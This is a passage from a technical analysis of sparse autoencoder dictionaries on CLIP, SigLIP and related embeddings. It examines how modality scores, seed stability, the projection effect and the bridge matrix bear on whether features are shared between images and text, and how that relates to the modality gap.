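| bell curve tightly around 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 68 percent |
| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.21 and 0.79 | 58 percent |
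| half between 0 and 0.1, half between 0.9 and 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 51 percent |

Most features in all three dictionaries count as cross-modal under the rule, even though images and texts activate nearly every feature of the first about equally and every feature of the last is strongly one-sided. The rule does not always produce a cross-modal majority. If 45 percent of the features scored exactly 0, 45 percent scored 1 and the rest scored 0.5, only that last tenth would count as cross-modal. But if 50 percent scored 0, 40 percent scored 1 and the rest scored 0.5, the lower cut-off would fall just below 0, so the features that fire only for texts would also count as cross-modal, making a majority of 60 percent. We therefore cannot tell from the majority that Yan and colleagues found alone how many of their features images and texts share.

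The moving cut-offs also explain why the paper seems to contradict itself, calling most raw CLIP features text-dominant in one place and cross-modal in another. It compares the scores with one half in the first case and with their average in the second. If the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.10, a feature that scores 0.52 counts as image-dominant, although images and texts activate it almost equally.

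### Do the three groups mean anything?

The sorting can still be useful for ranking features within one dictionary. Yan and colleagues tested it by deleting features. They took photos of men and women and matching texts, set one group of SAE features to zero, and measured how well the altered codes still matched the original gender label. (A score of 1 would be a perfect match.)

| Input | Nothing deleted | Image-dominant deleted | Text-dominant deleted | Random features deleted |
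|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Texts | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.639 | 0.699 |

For both images and texts, deleting the features of the input's own modality lowered the score most. Deleting image-dominant features left the text score unchanged to three decimals, as we would expect if those features hardly fire for text. The effects are modest, though. Deleting image-dominant features lowered the image score by 0.049, compared with 0.019 for random features, and the test covered only one attribute.

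They also used separate image and text models to measure how similar the inputs that most strongly activate each feature are to one another. If the groups are meaningful, the top images of an image-dominant feature should be more alike than those of a text-dominant feature, and the reverse should hold for texts. This was true of the SAE, with differences of 0.135 for images and 0.439 for texts, and of the non-negative network, with differences of 0.197 and 0.132. For CLIP's raw coordinates, both differences were negative (−0.118 and −0.07), so this pattern appears only after the SAE or the non-negative network has transformed the embeddings.

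The individual features look plausible. One image-dominant feature fires for repetitive patterns in many shapes and colours. One text-dominant feature fires for captions about happy couples, and another for strong emotion. A feature for people exercising or at work is classed as cross-modal, and its top images and top texts match. The images that most activate the happy-couples feature also mostly show couples, or people dressed in red, so a text-dominant feature in this scheme can still respond to images.

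### Four models and one kind of dictionary

Two months later, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, with 600,000 COCO embeddings for each. They chose BatchTopK after comparing Semi-NMF with SAEs that differ in how they discard low scores. Semi-NMF is an older method that factors the whole collection of embeddings into directions and non-negative weights. A ReLU SAE sets only negative scores to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. They found that the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than Semi-NMF at the same sparsity.

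This comparison scores dictionaries on reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, not on whether they use the same feature for a photo and its caption. A method that shares features but reconstructs slightly worse would therefore have ranked lower.

The standard setup had 4,096 features, of which about five are active for an embedding. Training went through the data 30 times, although the reconstruction error had settled after about ten, so the results are unlikely to reflect a dictionary that had not finished learning. (One of the published examples is a SigLIP feature numbered 5812, so at least one dictionary was larger.)

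Their modality score is simpler than the score of Yan and colleagues. For feature $i$, they average the activation over all images, average it over all texts, and compute the images' share of the sum:

$$M_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_i)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}(z_i)}$$

The averages include inputs for which a feature's activation is zero. Suppose a feature fires for 10 percent of images with an activation of 0.6, and for 1 percent of texts with an activation of 0.3. Its mean activation is then 0.060 for images and 0.003 for texts, and its modality score is 0.060/0.063, or 0.95. Each average covers only one modality, so having more captions than photos in the test data does not in itself shift the score.

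Empty pairs are not a problem for this score, which is defined as long as the feature activates at least once. But the two scores can differ for the same feature. For example, a feature might have activations of 0.90 for the photo and 0.10 for the caption in one pair, and 0.01 and 0.03 in another. The modality dominance score averages the photo's share of the activation in each pair, 0.90 and 0.25, to get 0.575. The modality score divides the mean photo activation, 0.455, by the sum of the photo and caption means, 0.520, to get 0.875. It is higher because strong activations count for more.

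Neither score measures meaning. The modality score doesn't use the pairing between images and captions, so a feature that fires for photos of zebras and for captions about buses can score 0.5. A feature can also score 0.5 while behaving differently in the two modalities, since rare but strong activations for images can balance frequent but weak ones for texts.

### Peaks at zero and one

Papadimitriou and colleagues drew a histogram of the modality scores of all features for each of the four models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. All four histograms peak at 0 and 1, with a smaller group of features around one half. Most features in each model therefore fire mainly for one modality.

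A second row of histograms weights each feature by its energy, its average activation over the whole dataset. A feature that fires for 8 percent of inputs with an activation of 0.5 has an energy of 0.04. One that fires for one input in 10,000 with an activation of 0.9 has an energy of 0.00009, so the first counts more than 400 times as much as the second. With this weighting, nearly all of the energy in all four models belongs to features that are close to exclusive to one modality, and the middle of each histogram is almost empty.

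The paper gives no percentages for either row and sets no cut-off for calling a feature unimodal. Its wording varies from "most" and "the majority" to "almost all" features. In their April 2025 summary, Papadimitriou and colleagues say more carefully that nearly all *high-energy* features are single-modality in use, which is the version the weighted histograms support best.

The raw and weighted histograms describe largely different features. In the SigLIP2 dictionaries, 512 features hold 99 percent of the energy, so on average each has nearly 700 times the energy of one of the other 3,584. Those little-used features make up seven-eighths of the raw histogram, but moving them all to 0.5 would change the bars of the weighted histogram by only one percentage point. If a dictionary contained thousands of rare features that fire for both images and text, the weighted histogram would not show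 them.

Without a bias vector, some of the energy has to go to what all photos share and what all captions share. Two photos in CLIP have an average cosine similarity of 0.47, so the mean of the photo embeddings has a length of about 0.69. A feature that points along this mean would have an average dot product of 0.69 with photos but about 0.22 with captions. It could fire for almost every photo and almost no caption, and it would have a very high energy without representing any particular content.

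Such features probably exist, since the team found that the directions that best separate images from text generally had very high energy. But these features cannot explain the whole result. If one of each photo's five active features represents what photos have in common, about four remain for content, and these would have to carry a good deal of the energy. For almost all of the energy to be one-sided, most of the content features in regular use must be one-sided too.

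Some of those content features are unimodal for obvious reasons. One CLIP feature fires for photos with the faded colours and rounded edges of old film prints, which captions seldom mention. A SigLIP feature fires for captions that guess or give opinions, often with words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and no photo can show a guess or an opinion. Another SigLIP feature fires for captions about blue things, but it is much less clear why photos of blue things should not activate it. The histograms count all three in the same way, so we cannot tell from the height of the peaks how often a concept that both modalities express has a separate feature for each. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for counterparts with a bridge score, which combines two features' joint activation on matching image-caption pairs with the similarity of their directions.

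They also released the dictionaries with an interactive map called VLM-Explore. Each feature is a dot, coloured by modality score and sized by energy. Selecting a dot shows the COCO photos or captions that activate that feature most.

### Two counts that seem to conflict

In the February count, most features were cross-modal, while in the April count, almost all were unimodal. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

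| | Yan and colleagues | Papadimitriou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs trained on | CLIP | CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, AIMv2 |
| Type and usual size | TopK, 1,024 features | BatchTopK, 4,096 features |
| Common vector subtracted | one for both modalities | none |
| Score | average of the image share in each pair | image share of the average activation |
| Cut-off | one standard deviation from the average | none |
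| Result | cross-modal majority | almost all features unimodal |
| Percentages | none | none |

The invented dictionaries showed that the February rule can classify most features as cross-modal where a reader of the April histograms would see only unimodal ones. This may explain the whole disagreement, but the SAEs also differ, and some of the disagreement could come from the smaller dictionary or the bias vector. A fixed cut-off, such as counting every feature with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, would have made the results easier to compare.

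The April study has the stronger evidence for a split because the pattern recurs in four models with different training. It appears with both CLIP's and SigLIP's losses, and in AIMv2, whose image encoder had no text encoder to match in pretraining. The split is therefore not specific to one loss or one company's model. However, all four models used some kind of contrastive objective for the final alignment of images and text, and the study applied the same SAE recipe to each of them on the same COCO data.

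### Five seeds

An SAE starts from random numbers, and another start can lead to another dictionary. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained five SAEs with different seeds on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features, and measured how similar the dictionaries were. The features come in no particular order, so they first had to find out which feature in one dictionary corresponds to which in the other. An algorithm searches all one-to-one matchings for the one with the highest total similarity, and the stability is the average similarity of the matched directions:

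$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are directions in the two dictionaries, $c$ is the number of features, and $\pi$ is the matching. If two dictionaries have three features each and the best matching gives cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the stability is 0.68.

The stability of the full dictionaries, averaged over the pairs of runs, was only 0.16. For just the 512 most used features of each run, it was 0.92, equivalent to an angle of about 23 degrees. The full matching must score at least as high as one that pairs the top 512 with each other and finds the best matching for the rest. The other 3,584 features can therefore average no more than about 0.05 among themselves, which is close to perpendicular.

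The low figure therefore comes from features that hardly ever fire. Some of them are coherent, such as one for Valentine's Day hearts, but they help so little with reconstruction that one run finds them and the next does not. Features like "red" and "two women" help with many inputs, and every run tends to find them. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that claims about the dictionary should rest on the high-energy features. This suits the energy-weighted histograms but weakens the raw ones, because most of the features in the raw histograms could change in another run.

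Stability compares the directions of features, not their modality. Two runs could contain nearly the same direction, but the corresponding features could fire on different inputs, because firing also depends on the encoder and the competing features. Well-matched features probably have similar modality scores, but the figure of 0.92 does not measure this.

### Seven mixtures of images and text

A dictionary might also split because of its training data. If captions greatly outnumber photos, for example, training might devote most features to captions simply because they contribute more of the total error. To test this, the team trained SAEs on seven mixtures, ranging from five image embeddings per text embedding to five text embeddings per image embedding.

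Dictionaries trained on a higher proportion of images had a higher proportion of image features, and the same was true for text. The number of image features in a dictionary therefore depends partly on the training mixture, so raw counts from studies with different mixtures aren't comparable.

The most used features changed much less. Similar high-energy image and text features appeared with all seven mixtures. Papadimitriou and colleagues show this with maps made by UMAP, a method that plots high-dimensional points on a plane and keeps neighbours together where possible. The maps are coloured by modality score, so they show modality, which the seed comparison does not. But similarity between maps is weaker evidence than a matching score, and UMAP can distort the distances between groups of points.

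### A bias that every run shares

The two checks make it very unlikely that the high-energy unimodal features come from one random start, or from having too many photos or captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues infer that these features are a consistent part of the model and not simply a reflection of the data. The checks don't fully support this inference, because every run used the same kind of encoder, the same reconstruction loss and the same strict limit on active features. If any of these favours unimodal features, it would do so in every run.

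For example, suppose that a model does store "zebra" as one direction $s$ shared by photos and words, and that the modality gap is a separate direction $g$, perpendicular to $s$. The photo has the embedding $0.91s+0.41g$, and the words have $0.91s-0.41g$. An SAE limited to one feature per embedding has two obvious options.

| Dictionary | Error for the photo | Error for the words |
|---|---|---|
| one shared feature along $s$ | 0.17 | 0.17 |
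| one feature along each embedding | 0 | 0 |

Training minimizes the error, so it favors the second dictionary, in which both features are unimodal even though the model's zebra direction is shared. Using a different seed or five photos for every caption would not change this. A shared dictionary can also reach zero error if it has separate features for $g$ and $-g$, but then each embedding needs two active features instead of one. That is a large share of the roughly five allowed, but extra features in the dictionary carry almost no penalty, as shown by the 3,584 that SigLIP2's SAEs barely use.

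The example shows that a stable split can arise from a shared concept, but not that this happened in CLIP or SigLIP2, where the photo and the words may really have different zebra directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute some of the one-sidedness to the SAE, because its selection step can make a feature fire for one modality even when its direction barely distinguishes the two. Running more seeds can't separate these possibilities, which would require changing something all the earlier runs shared, such as the loss, the limit on active features, or the two averages that SpLiCE subtracted at the start.

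## How a feature that fires on one modality can carry shared meaning

A photo and its caption can be similar in CLIP's space without having a single active feature in common. The SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues have no common vector to add back, so they rebuild every embedding purely as a weighted sum of directions. The dot product of a rebuilt photo $\hat{x}$ and a rebuilt caption $\hat{y}$ is then a sum over pairs of features, one from each sparse code:

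$$\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y}=\sum_i\sum_j z_i(x)\,z_j(y)\;(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on the photo, $z_j(y)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the caption, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions. Suppose the photo activates only feature 1 and the caption only feature 2, each at 0.8. The dot product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.38, if the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, and zero if they are perpendicular. A dictionary of unimodal features can therefore reproduce the match between photos and captions, as long as the image features and text features for the same content point in similar directions.

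In the second half of their 2025 study, Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that many unimodal features point almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from text, and that pairs of these features connect the two modalities.

### Features as modality classifiers

To find out how much a feature's direction has to do with modality, they used the direction as a classifier. They projected image and text embeddings onto it, which gives one number per embedding, and measured how well that number separates images from texts. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the same test and describes the computation in more detail. The test takes equal numbers of images and texts, subtracts the overall average from every embedding, and computes the dot product with the feature's direction. For an image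 feature, embeddings with a positive result are classified as images and those with a negative result as texts. An accuracy of 100 percent means that the direction separates the modalities perfectly, and 50 percent is chance.

Papadimitriou and colleagues present the results as histograms, without percentages. The features with an accuracy near 100 percent generally have very high energy (mean activation). Many other features, especially low-energy ones, score close to 50 percent, and CLIP and AIMv2 have especially many of these. The less accurate features still account for a significant amount of the energy in the energy-weighted histograms, so they aren't all features that rarely fire.

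The team reads an accuracy of 50 percent as a sign that a feature is perpendicular to every direction that defines modality, and therefore probably encodes some meaning that does not depend on modality. Since many features come close to 50 percent, they conclude that these features encode largely cross-modal meaning even though only one modality activates them. (The paper's abstract has the geometry backwards, placing many features close to "the subspace defining modality". The test and the rest of the paper support the opposite, that they are nearly perpendicular to it.)

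### What would a random direction score?

In 512 dimensions, a random direction is typically nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the one from the mean text embedding to the mean image embedding, with a cosine of about 0.04 in size. To conclude anything from near-perpendicular features, we need to know how often random directions would be as close to perpendicular in the same test. Papadimitriou and colleagues do not report this baseline.

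We can use the measurements of Liang and colleagues to estimate how well such a direction separates CLIP's image and text embeddings. The image and text means are 0.82 apart, so along a direction with a cosine of 0.044 to the gap they are 0.82 × 0.044, or 0.036, apart. The average cosine is 0.47 between photos and 0.51 between captions, so each modality has a total variance of about 0.5 around its own mean. If that variance is spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the standard deviation along the direction is about 0.032. The two means are therefore a little more than one standard deviation apart. If the embeddings of each modality follow a bell curve along the direction, a cut halfway between the means classifies 72 percent of them correctly.

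The average accuracy over all random directions is about 67 percent, because many directions have a cosine smaller than 0.044. About one random direction in six would score below 55 percent. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, that proportion would give about 700 near-chance classifiers that carry no meaning.

This estimate depends on the size of the gap but not on the number of dimensions, since more dimensions shrink the distance and the spread by the same factor. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured distances of 1.04 for SigLIP and 1.05 for SigLIP2 on COCO. If the average cosine between an image and an unrelated text is near zero in those models, random directions would average about 71 percent, and fewer of them would fall near 50 percent than in CLIP. So we should expect CLIP to have more near-chance features than the SigLIP models even if all the directions were random, which may partly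 or wholly explain the difference between models that Papadimitriou and colleagues point out.

The estimate could also turn out in their favour. If far more than a sixth of CLIP's features score below 55 percent, something keeps them away from the gap direction, which would be a real finding about the dictionary. Settling this would require comparing the published histograms with a histogram for random directions. High-energy features would be best compared separately, because the seed experiment showed that the directions of low-energy features are mostly different in every run.

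### Rare features look neutral

The test also averages over all embeddings, while a sparse feature is about only a few of them, and a random baseline would not fix this. The SigLIP feature for captions that guess or give opinions is an example. If 2 percent of captions do this and score high along the feature's direction, while the scores of the other captions are distributed exactly like those of photos, no threshold on these scores can classify more than 51 percent of the embeddings correctly. The feature would then look almost perfectly neutral, even though it encodes something that only text can express.

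Most features are rarer than that. With five active features per embedding and 4,096 in the dictionary, the average feature fires for about 0.12 percent of embeddings. The classifier uses the overall distribution of a feature's scores, and Dhimoïla and colleagues note that a bimodal feature's scores on the few pairs that activate it barely affect that distribution.

The test would be more informative if it compared inputs with the same content. For a giraffe feature, we would compare the scores of giraffe photos and giraffe captions. If the scores overlap, the direction represents giraffes in both modalities. If only the captions score high, it doesn't, whatever its accuracy over the whole dataset.

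A feature that scores near 50 percent on the classifier test is not just a marker for "this is an image" or "this is text", because a marker that applied to every embedding of one modality would score near 100 percent. The test does not establish whether the feature has a meaning that both modalities share.

### The projection effect

A feature can activate for only one modality even when images and text score almost alike along its direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the step in which the SAE discards low scores, and they call it the projection effect. A small but consistent difference in scores can put one modality above the cutoff and leave the other below it.

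For a worked example, take a space with three axes, one for what all images have in common, one for what all texts have in common, and one for giraffes. A giraffe photo has the embedding (0.9, 0, 0.436) and its caption has (0, 0.9, 0.436). Both have length 1, and their cosine of 0.19 comes entirely from the giraffe axis. A feature points along (0, 0.3, 0.954), so it is mostly about giraffes and leans a little toward text. If the encoder takes dot products with this direction, the scores are

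$$\text{photo: } 0.436\times0.954=0.42,\qquad \text{caption: } 0.9\times0.3+0.436\times0.954=0.69.$$

The giraffe axis adds 0.42 to both scores, and the lean toward text adds 0.27 to the caption's. The threshold is 0.5, so the feature fires for the caption and not for the photo. Its modality score is 0, and anyone who looked only at its activations would call it a text feature.

If the threshold is lowered to 0.4, the same feature fires for both inputs, with a modality score of 0.42/(0.42 + 0.69), or 0.38, even though the embeddings and the direction haven't changed. A feature along the giraffe axis alone, (0, 0, 1), would be neutral between the modalities, but it scores only 0.436 for either input, so it doesn't fire at the higher threshold.

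The lean is exaggerated here, though. This feature has a cosine of 0.21 with the line between the photo and the caption, about five times the typical value for a random direction in CLIP. Given CLIP's gap and spread, a direction that leaned this far would separate images from texts with more than 99 percent accuracy, so it would not be one of the near-chance features that the effect is meant to explain.

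A much smaller lean can still make a feature one-sided if the feature is rare. The table models a feature's scores as two bell curves of equal width, one for images and one for captions, with the caption curve shifted upward. The threshold is three standard deviations above the image average.

| Accuracy as a modality classifier | Images above the threshold | Captions above the threshold | Captions' share of the firings |
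|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.13 percent | 50 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.63 percent | 82 percent |
| 72 percent | 0.13 percent | 3.3 percent | 96 percent |

At 72 percent accuracy, the image and text curves mostly overlap, but nearly everything above the threshold is text. Papadimitriou and colleagues show the same pattern in their April 2025 summary, which plots one feature's scores. Images and texts are hard to tell apart in the plot, but only texts score above the dotted line that marks the threshold.

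The projection effect explains how a feature can fire mostly for one modality even though its direction is fairly neutral. It also weakens the case that such features carry shared meaning. The feature in the last row separates the two modalities about as well as a typical random direction does, and a strict threshold makes it almost text-only whether or not it represents anything. The effect disappears at exactly 50 percent, at least with bell curves of equal width, so a feature that scores 50 percent and still fires for only one modality needs another explanation.

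A feature may fire on only one modality because its content is rare and appears only in that modality, as with the captions that give opinions. The encoder may also be the cause, since it determines when a feature fires, while the classifier test uses the decoder's directions. The encoder's direction for giraffes could lean strongly toward text even if the decoder's didn't lean at all.

Dhimoïla and colleagues found even sharper mismatches between a feature's direction and when it fires. In their standard SAEs, a significant number of unimodal features classified the *opposite* modality. For example, texts might score higher on average than images on a feature that fires only for images. These SAEs choose features one at a time and score each one against the part of the embedding that earlier choices left unexplained, so a feature's average score over whole embeddings can be a poor guide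 to when it fires.

### The bridge matrix

The classifier test examines one feature at a time. To find out which image features and text features belong together, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge matrix, with a row and a column for every feature in the dictionary:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[z_i(x)\,z_j(y)\big]\times(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The first factor, co-activation, is the activation of feature $i$ on the image times the activation of feature $j$ on the text, averaged over all matching image-text pairs. The second factor is the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions. An entry is large only if both factors are large. It is zero if the features often fire together but have orthogonal directions, or if they have the same direction but never fire together on a matching pair.

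The giraffe caption has a feature at (0, 0.3, 0.954). A second feature, at (0.3, 0, 0.954), mirrors it but leans toward images. This feature scores 0.69 for the photo and 0.42 for the caption, so at a threshold of 0.5 it fires only for the photo. On this pair, the co-activation of the two features is 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.47. Their cosine is 0.954 × 0.954, or 0.91, because only the giraffe axis contributes to it. If this were the only pair in the dataset, the entry in the image feature's row and the text feature's column would be 0.47 × 0.91 = 0.43.

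If one matching pair in a hundred is about giraffes and the two features never fire together otherwise, the average co-activation is a hundredth of its value for a giraffe pair, and the entry is 0.0043. The entry with the features swapped is zero because the text feature never fires for a photo. So the matrix is not symmetric, although the cosine part is.

Comparing this definition with the sum at the start of the section shows exactly what the matrix measures. Its entries add up to the average dot product between a rebuilt image and its rebuilt text, so each entry is the contribution of one pair of features to that average. (In the example, the dot product of the rebuilt embeddings is 0.43, while the originals have 0.19. Two features are not enough to rebuild them well.)

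A pair of features can raise the average similarity of matching photos and captions without helping CLIP match them. CLIP's loss depends on how much higher the right caption scores than the wrong ones, but the bridge matrix includes only the right ones. For example, one feature might point along the mean photo embedding and fire for every photo, while another does the same for captions. Their average activations would be about 0.69 and 0.71, and with Liang and colleagues' figures the cosine between the two means is about 0.31. The pair's entry in the matrix would therefore be about 0.15, some 35 times the entry for giraffes. Shuffling all the captions would hardly change that entry, so the pair gives no information about which caption belongs to which photo.

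Subtracting the co-activation that remains after shuffling the captions would remove this problem. Using correlation has much the same effect and also keeps common features from outranking rare ones. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) matched image and text features by correlation and found that matched features still differ in direction.

### Bananas and surfboards

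Papadimitriou and colleagues built the bridge matrix into VLM-Explore, their interactive map of the dictionaries. When a user selects a feature, the tool draws lines from it to the features with which it has the highest bridge scores, with thicker lines for higher scores.

In the CLIP dictionary, for example, a text feature that fires for captions about bananas is connected to several image features. Their top photos show bananas on a table, in someone's hand, or cut up. The text feature is far from these image features on the map, which places features by direction, so a user who looked only for neighbours would have missed them. (UMAP distorts long distances, so this does not mean that their cosines are low.)

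The links between image features and text features are many-to-many. An image feature for surfboards links to a group of text features with related descriptions, and each text feature can link to several image features. A dictionary can produce the right dot products without matching image and text features one to one, because each dot product can sum small contributions from many pairs.

The team also shows links for concepts beyond objects, such as "man skateboarding", "holding umbrella", "black and white" and "wooden". The team's labels are sometimes narrower than the features. One of the top captions for the feature labeled "cat sitting" is about a dog on a chair, so the feature may be about pets on chairs.

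These examples make it plausible that the score finds related features, but we can't tell from them how often it does. The team doesn't report how many unimodal features have a convincing partner, or how often independent judges agree that two linked features mean the same thing. A count of features with convincing partners would also help show how often a shared concept has a separate feature in each modality, which the modality-score histograms left unclear.

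### Two meanings of "bridge"

In the 2025 study, a bridge is a pair of features. Typically one fires for images and the other for text, and neither has to fire for both. Later papers also use the word for a single feature that both modalities activate. Dhimoïla and colleagues, for example, adopt the bridge matrix but describe bridges as features that are active in both image and text embeddings, which makes them bimodal.

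A dictionary in which no feature ever fires for both modalities can have thousands of bridges in the first sense, but it has none in the second. Kaushik and colleagues draw this distinction when they introduce their own score. They note that the bridge score applies to a pair of features, while theirs applies to a single feature and is zero if that feature never fires for both modalities.

Bimodal features appear on the diagonal of the bridge matrix, where each feature is paired with itself. The cosine there is 1, so the entry is the feature's average co-activation on matching image-text pairs. If the threshold in the giraffe example were 0.4, the neutral feature (0, 0, 1) would fire at 0.436 for both inputs, and its diagonal entry for that image-text pair would be 0.19. A bimodal feature can also pair with other features, off the diagonal.

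The share of the total bridge score that comes from pairs of unimodal features depends on the dictionary. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured it in a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP with 4,096 features, eight per embedding dimension, of which about 20 were active per embedding. They called a feature bimodal if its modality score, computed from mean squared activations, was between 0.05 and 0.95. Pairs with at least one bimodal feature had a total score 0.97 times that of pairs with none, so the split was almost even. This suggests that the few bimodal features in an ordinary dictionary can contribute a disproportionately large share of the bridge score. The split may differ for Papadimitriou and colleagues, who allowed only about five active features per embedding and used different data.

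In this report, a "bridge pair" is an image feature and a text feature that fire on matching inputs and point in similar directions. A single feature that fires on both images and text is a bimodal feature.

### Correlation without removal

Both parts of the bridge score come from observing a finished dictionary. Papadimitriou and colleagues say that bridge pairs help the model align images with text, but they do not remove any features to see whether the alignment gets worse. A pair can have a high score whether or not retrieval depends on it.

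Features can co-activate because the things they stand for occur together. Photos of giraffes usually show grassland, and their captions usually mention the giraffe. An image feature for dry grassland and a text feature for giraffes would fire on many of the same pairs, and if CLIP has learned to place grassland near giraffes, their directions may also be similar. The bridge score would be high even though the two features stand for different things. One could test how much the grassland feature contributes to retrieval by removing it from the photos' embeddings and checking whether they still retrieve the right giraffe captions.

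Dhimoïla and colleagues included removal in their evaluation because their summaries of the bridge matrix ignore the contrastive side of alignment. They then disputed the 2025 interpretation, arguing from experiments with a different SAE that bimodal features carry the shared information. The bridge matrix cannot show which view is right, because retraining the dictionary can produce different features, and therefore different bridges, for the same embeddings.

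## What unimodal features imply about the modality gap, and what they do not

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of its space, and sparse dictionaries of these embeddings contain separate image and text features. The two findings are related, but neither follows from the other. Dhimoïla and colleagues treat them as the same fact in their introduction, where they call the segregation of dictionaries by modality "the concept-based view" of the modality gap. The gap is a difference between two averages and the modality score is a ratio of two averages, so we can write the gap in terms of the score. The derivation and the two invented cases below are our own.

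### From modality scores to the distance between the means

Let $a_i$ be the mean activation of feature $i$ over images and $t_i$ its mean activation over texts. An SAE with one bias $b$ for both modalities rebuilds each embedding as $b$ plus a weighted sum of directions. If we average the rebuilt images, average the rebuilt texts and subtract, the bias drops out:

$$\hat\Delta=\Big(b+\sum_i a_i d_i\Big)-\Big(b+\sum_i t_i d_i\Big)=\sum_i (a_i-t_i)\,d_i$$

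The modality score is $M_i=a_i/(a_i+t_i)$, which gives

$$a_i-t_i=(2M_i-1)(a_i+t_i),$$

and therefore

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_i (2M_i-1)(a_i+t_i)\,d_i.$$

The factor $2M_i-1$ is 1 for an image-only feature, −1 for a text-only feature and 0 for a balanced one, so only unbalanced features contribute to the gap. A feature with a mean activation of 0.060 for images and 0.003 for texts contributes a vector of length 0.057 along its direction.

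These contributions are vectors, so they can add up or cancel. In the projection example, the image and text features for giraffes are (0.3, 0, 0.954) and (0, 0.3, 0.954). If each has a mean activation of 0.005 in its own modality, their joint contribution is 0.005 × (0.3, −0.3, 0), which has a length of 0.0021, compared with 0.0071 for two perpendicular features with the same activations. The shared giraffe component cancels, leaving only the small component specific to each modality. A dictionary can therefore have thousands of bridge pairs that add very little to the gap.

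The identity holds for Papadimitriou and colleagues' modality score but not for Dhimoïla and colleagues' version, which uses mean squared activations. A feature that fires at 0.2 for 10 percent of images and at 0.4 for 2.5 percent of texts has a mean square of 0.004 in both modalities, so its squared score is exactly 0.5. But its mean activations are 0.02 and 0.01, so it contributes 0.01 to the gap. The score also depends on rescaling. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) multiplies the energy of texts by one fifth before computing modality scores. If that energy is a total over five captions per photo, the factor converts it to an average per caption. If it is already an average, the factor gives a perfectly balanced feature a score of 0.83.

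The vector $\hat\Delta$ is the gap between reconstructions. To get the gap between the original embeddings, we add the mean reconstruction error for images minus the mean error for texts. This correction seems to be small in practice. On web image-text pairs from LAION, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured a distance of 0.72 between the image and text means of CLIP's original embeddings and 0.723 between those of the reconstructions, although the reconstructions had a squared error of about 0.15. The two distances are about as close for their five other models.

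If an SAE has a separate bias for each modality, as in Kaushik and colleagues' group-sparse training, the expression for the modality gap has another term, the image bias minus the text bias. That term can account for the whole gap, in which case the features' contributions must sum to roughly zero, however many features are unimodal.

### How much imbalance does a gap require?

With a shared bias and accurate reconstructions, a gap can exist only if some features are unbalanced. The identity also implies that the differences $|a_i-t_i|$ add up to at least the size of the gap, because the length of a sum of vectors cannot exceed the sum of their lengths.

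In Dhimoïla and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE for CLIP, the activations for one embedding add up to 2.65 on average. The mean activations for images and texts therefore add up to about 5.3 in total, and a gap of 0.72 requires the differences between each feature's image and text means to add up to at least 14 percent or so of that total. If every feature fired for only one modality, they would add up to 100 percent. The bound therefore allows every feature to have a modality score between 0.43 and 0.57. It is loose, because it is reached only if all the contributions point the same way, but it shows that one can infer little about a dictionary from the size of the gap.

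### A gap with almost no split

Suppose there are 100 concepts, each with one direction $c_k$ that images and texts share. Every image also contains a constant direction $u$, every text contains another constant direction $v$, and all 102 directions are perpendicular:

$$x_k=\frac{c_k+u}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_k=\frac{c_k+v}{\sqrt2}$$

A dictionary with these 102 directions reconstructs every embedding perfectly from two active features. The 100 concept features fire equally for images and texts, so they score 0.5, and only $u$ and $v$ are unimodal. The image and text means differ by $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, so the modality gap is 1. The cosine is 0.5 between a matching image and text and 0 between any other image and text, so retrieval is perfect.

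This picture of CLIP is somewhat realistic. The average cosine between two images is 0.505 here, compared with the 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured for photos.

The two unimodal features make up 2 percent of the dictionary but account for half of the total activation, because each is active on every input from its modality. A histogram weighted by energy (mean activation) would therefore have half its mass at the two ends. The histograms of Papadimitriou and colleagues have nearly all their mass at the ends, so their dictionaries differ from this one.

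The same 200 embeddings have another perfect dictionary. It has 200 features, each pointing along one embedding and active only for that embedding. Every feature is therefore unimodal, and no image shares an active feature with its text, but the gap is still 1. If an SAE may use two features per embedding, reconstruction error alone does not favor either dictionary.

Real dictionaries contain something like $u$ and $v$. Dhimoïla and colleagues examined the unimodal features with the highest energy (mean squared activation) in SAEs that pick features one at a time. The text-only features had an average pairwise cosine of 0.96 and never fired together. Collectively, they fired on 46 percent of all embeddings, or about 92 percent of texts if half of the embeddings are texts. The researchers interpret these features as small variations around one constant text direction, and they found the same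 pattern in every model they tested. A raw count of unimodal features can therefore include the same constant direction many times.

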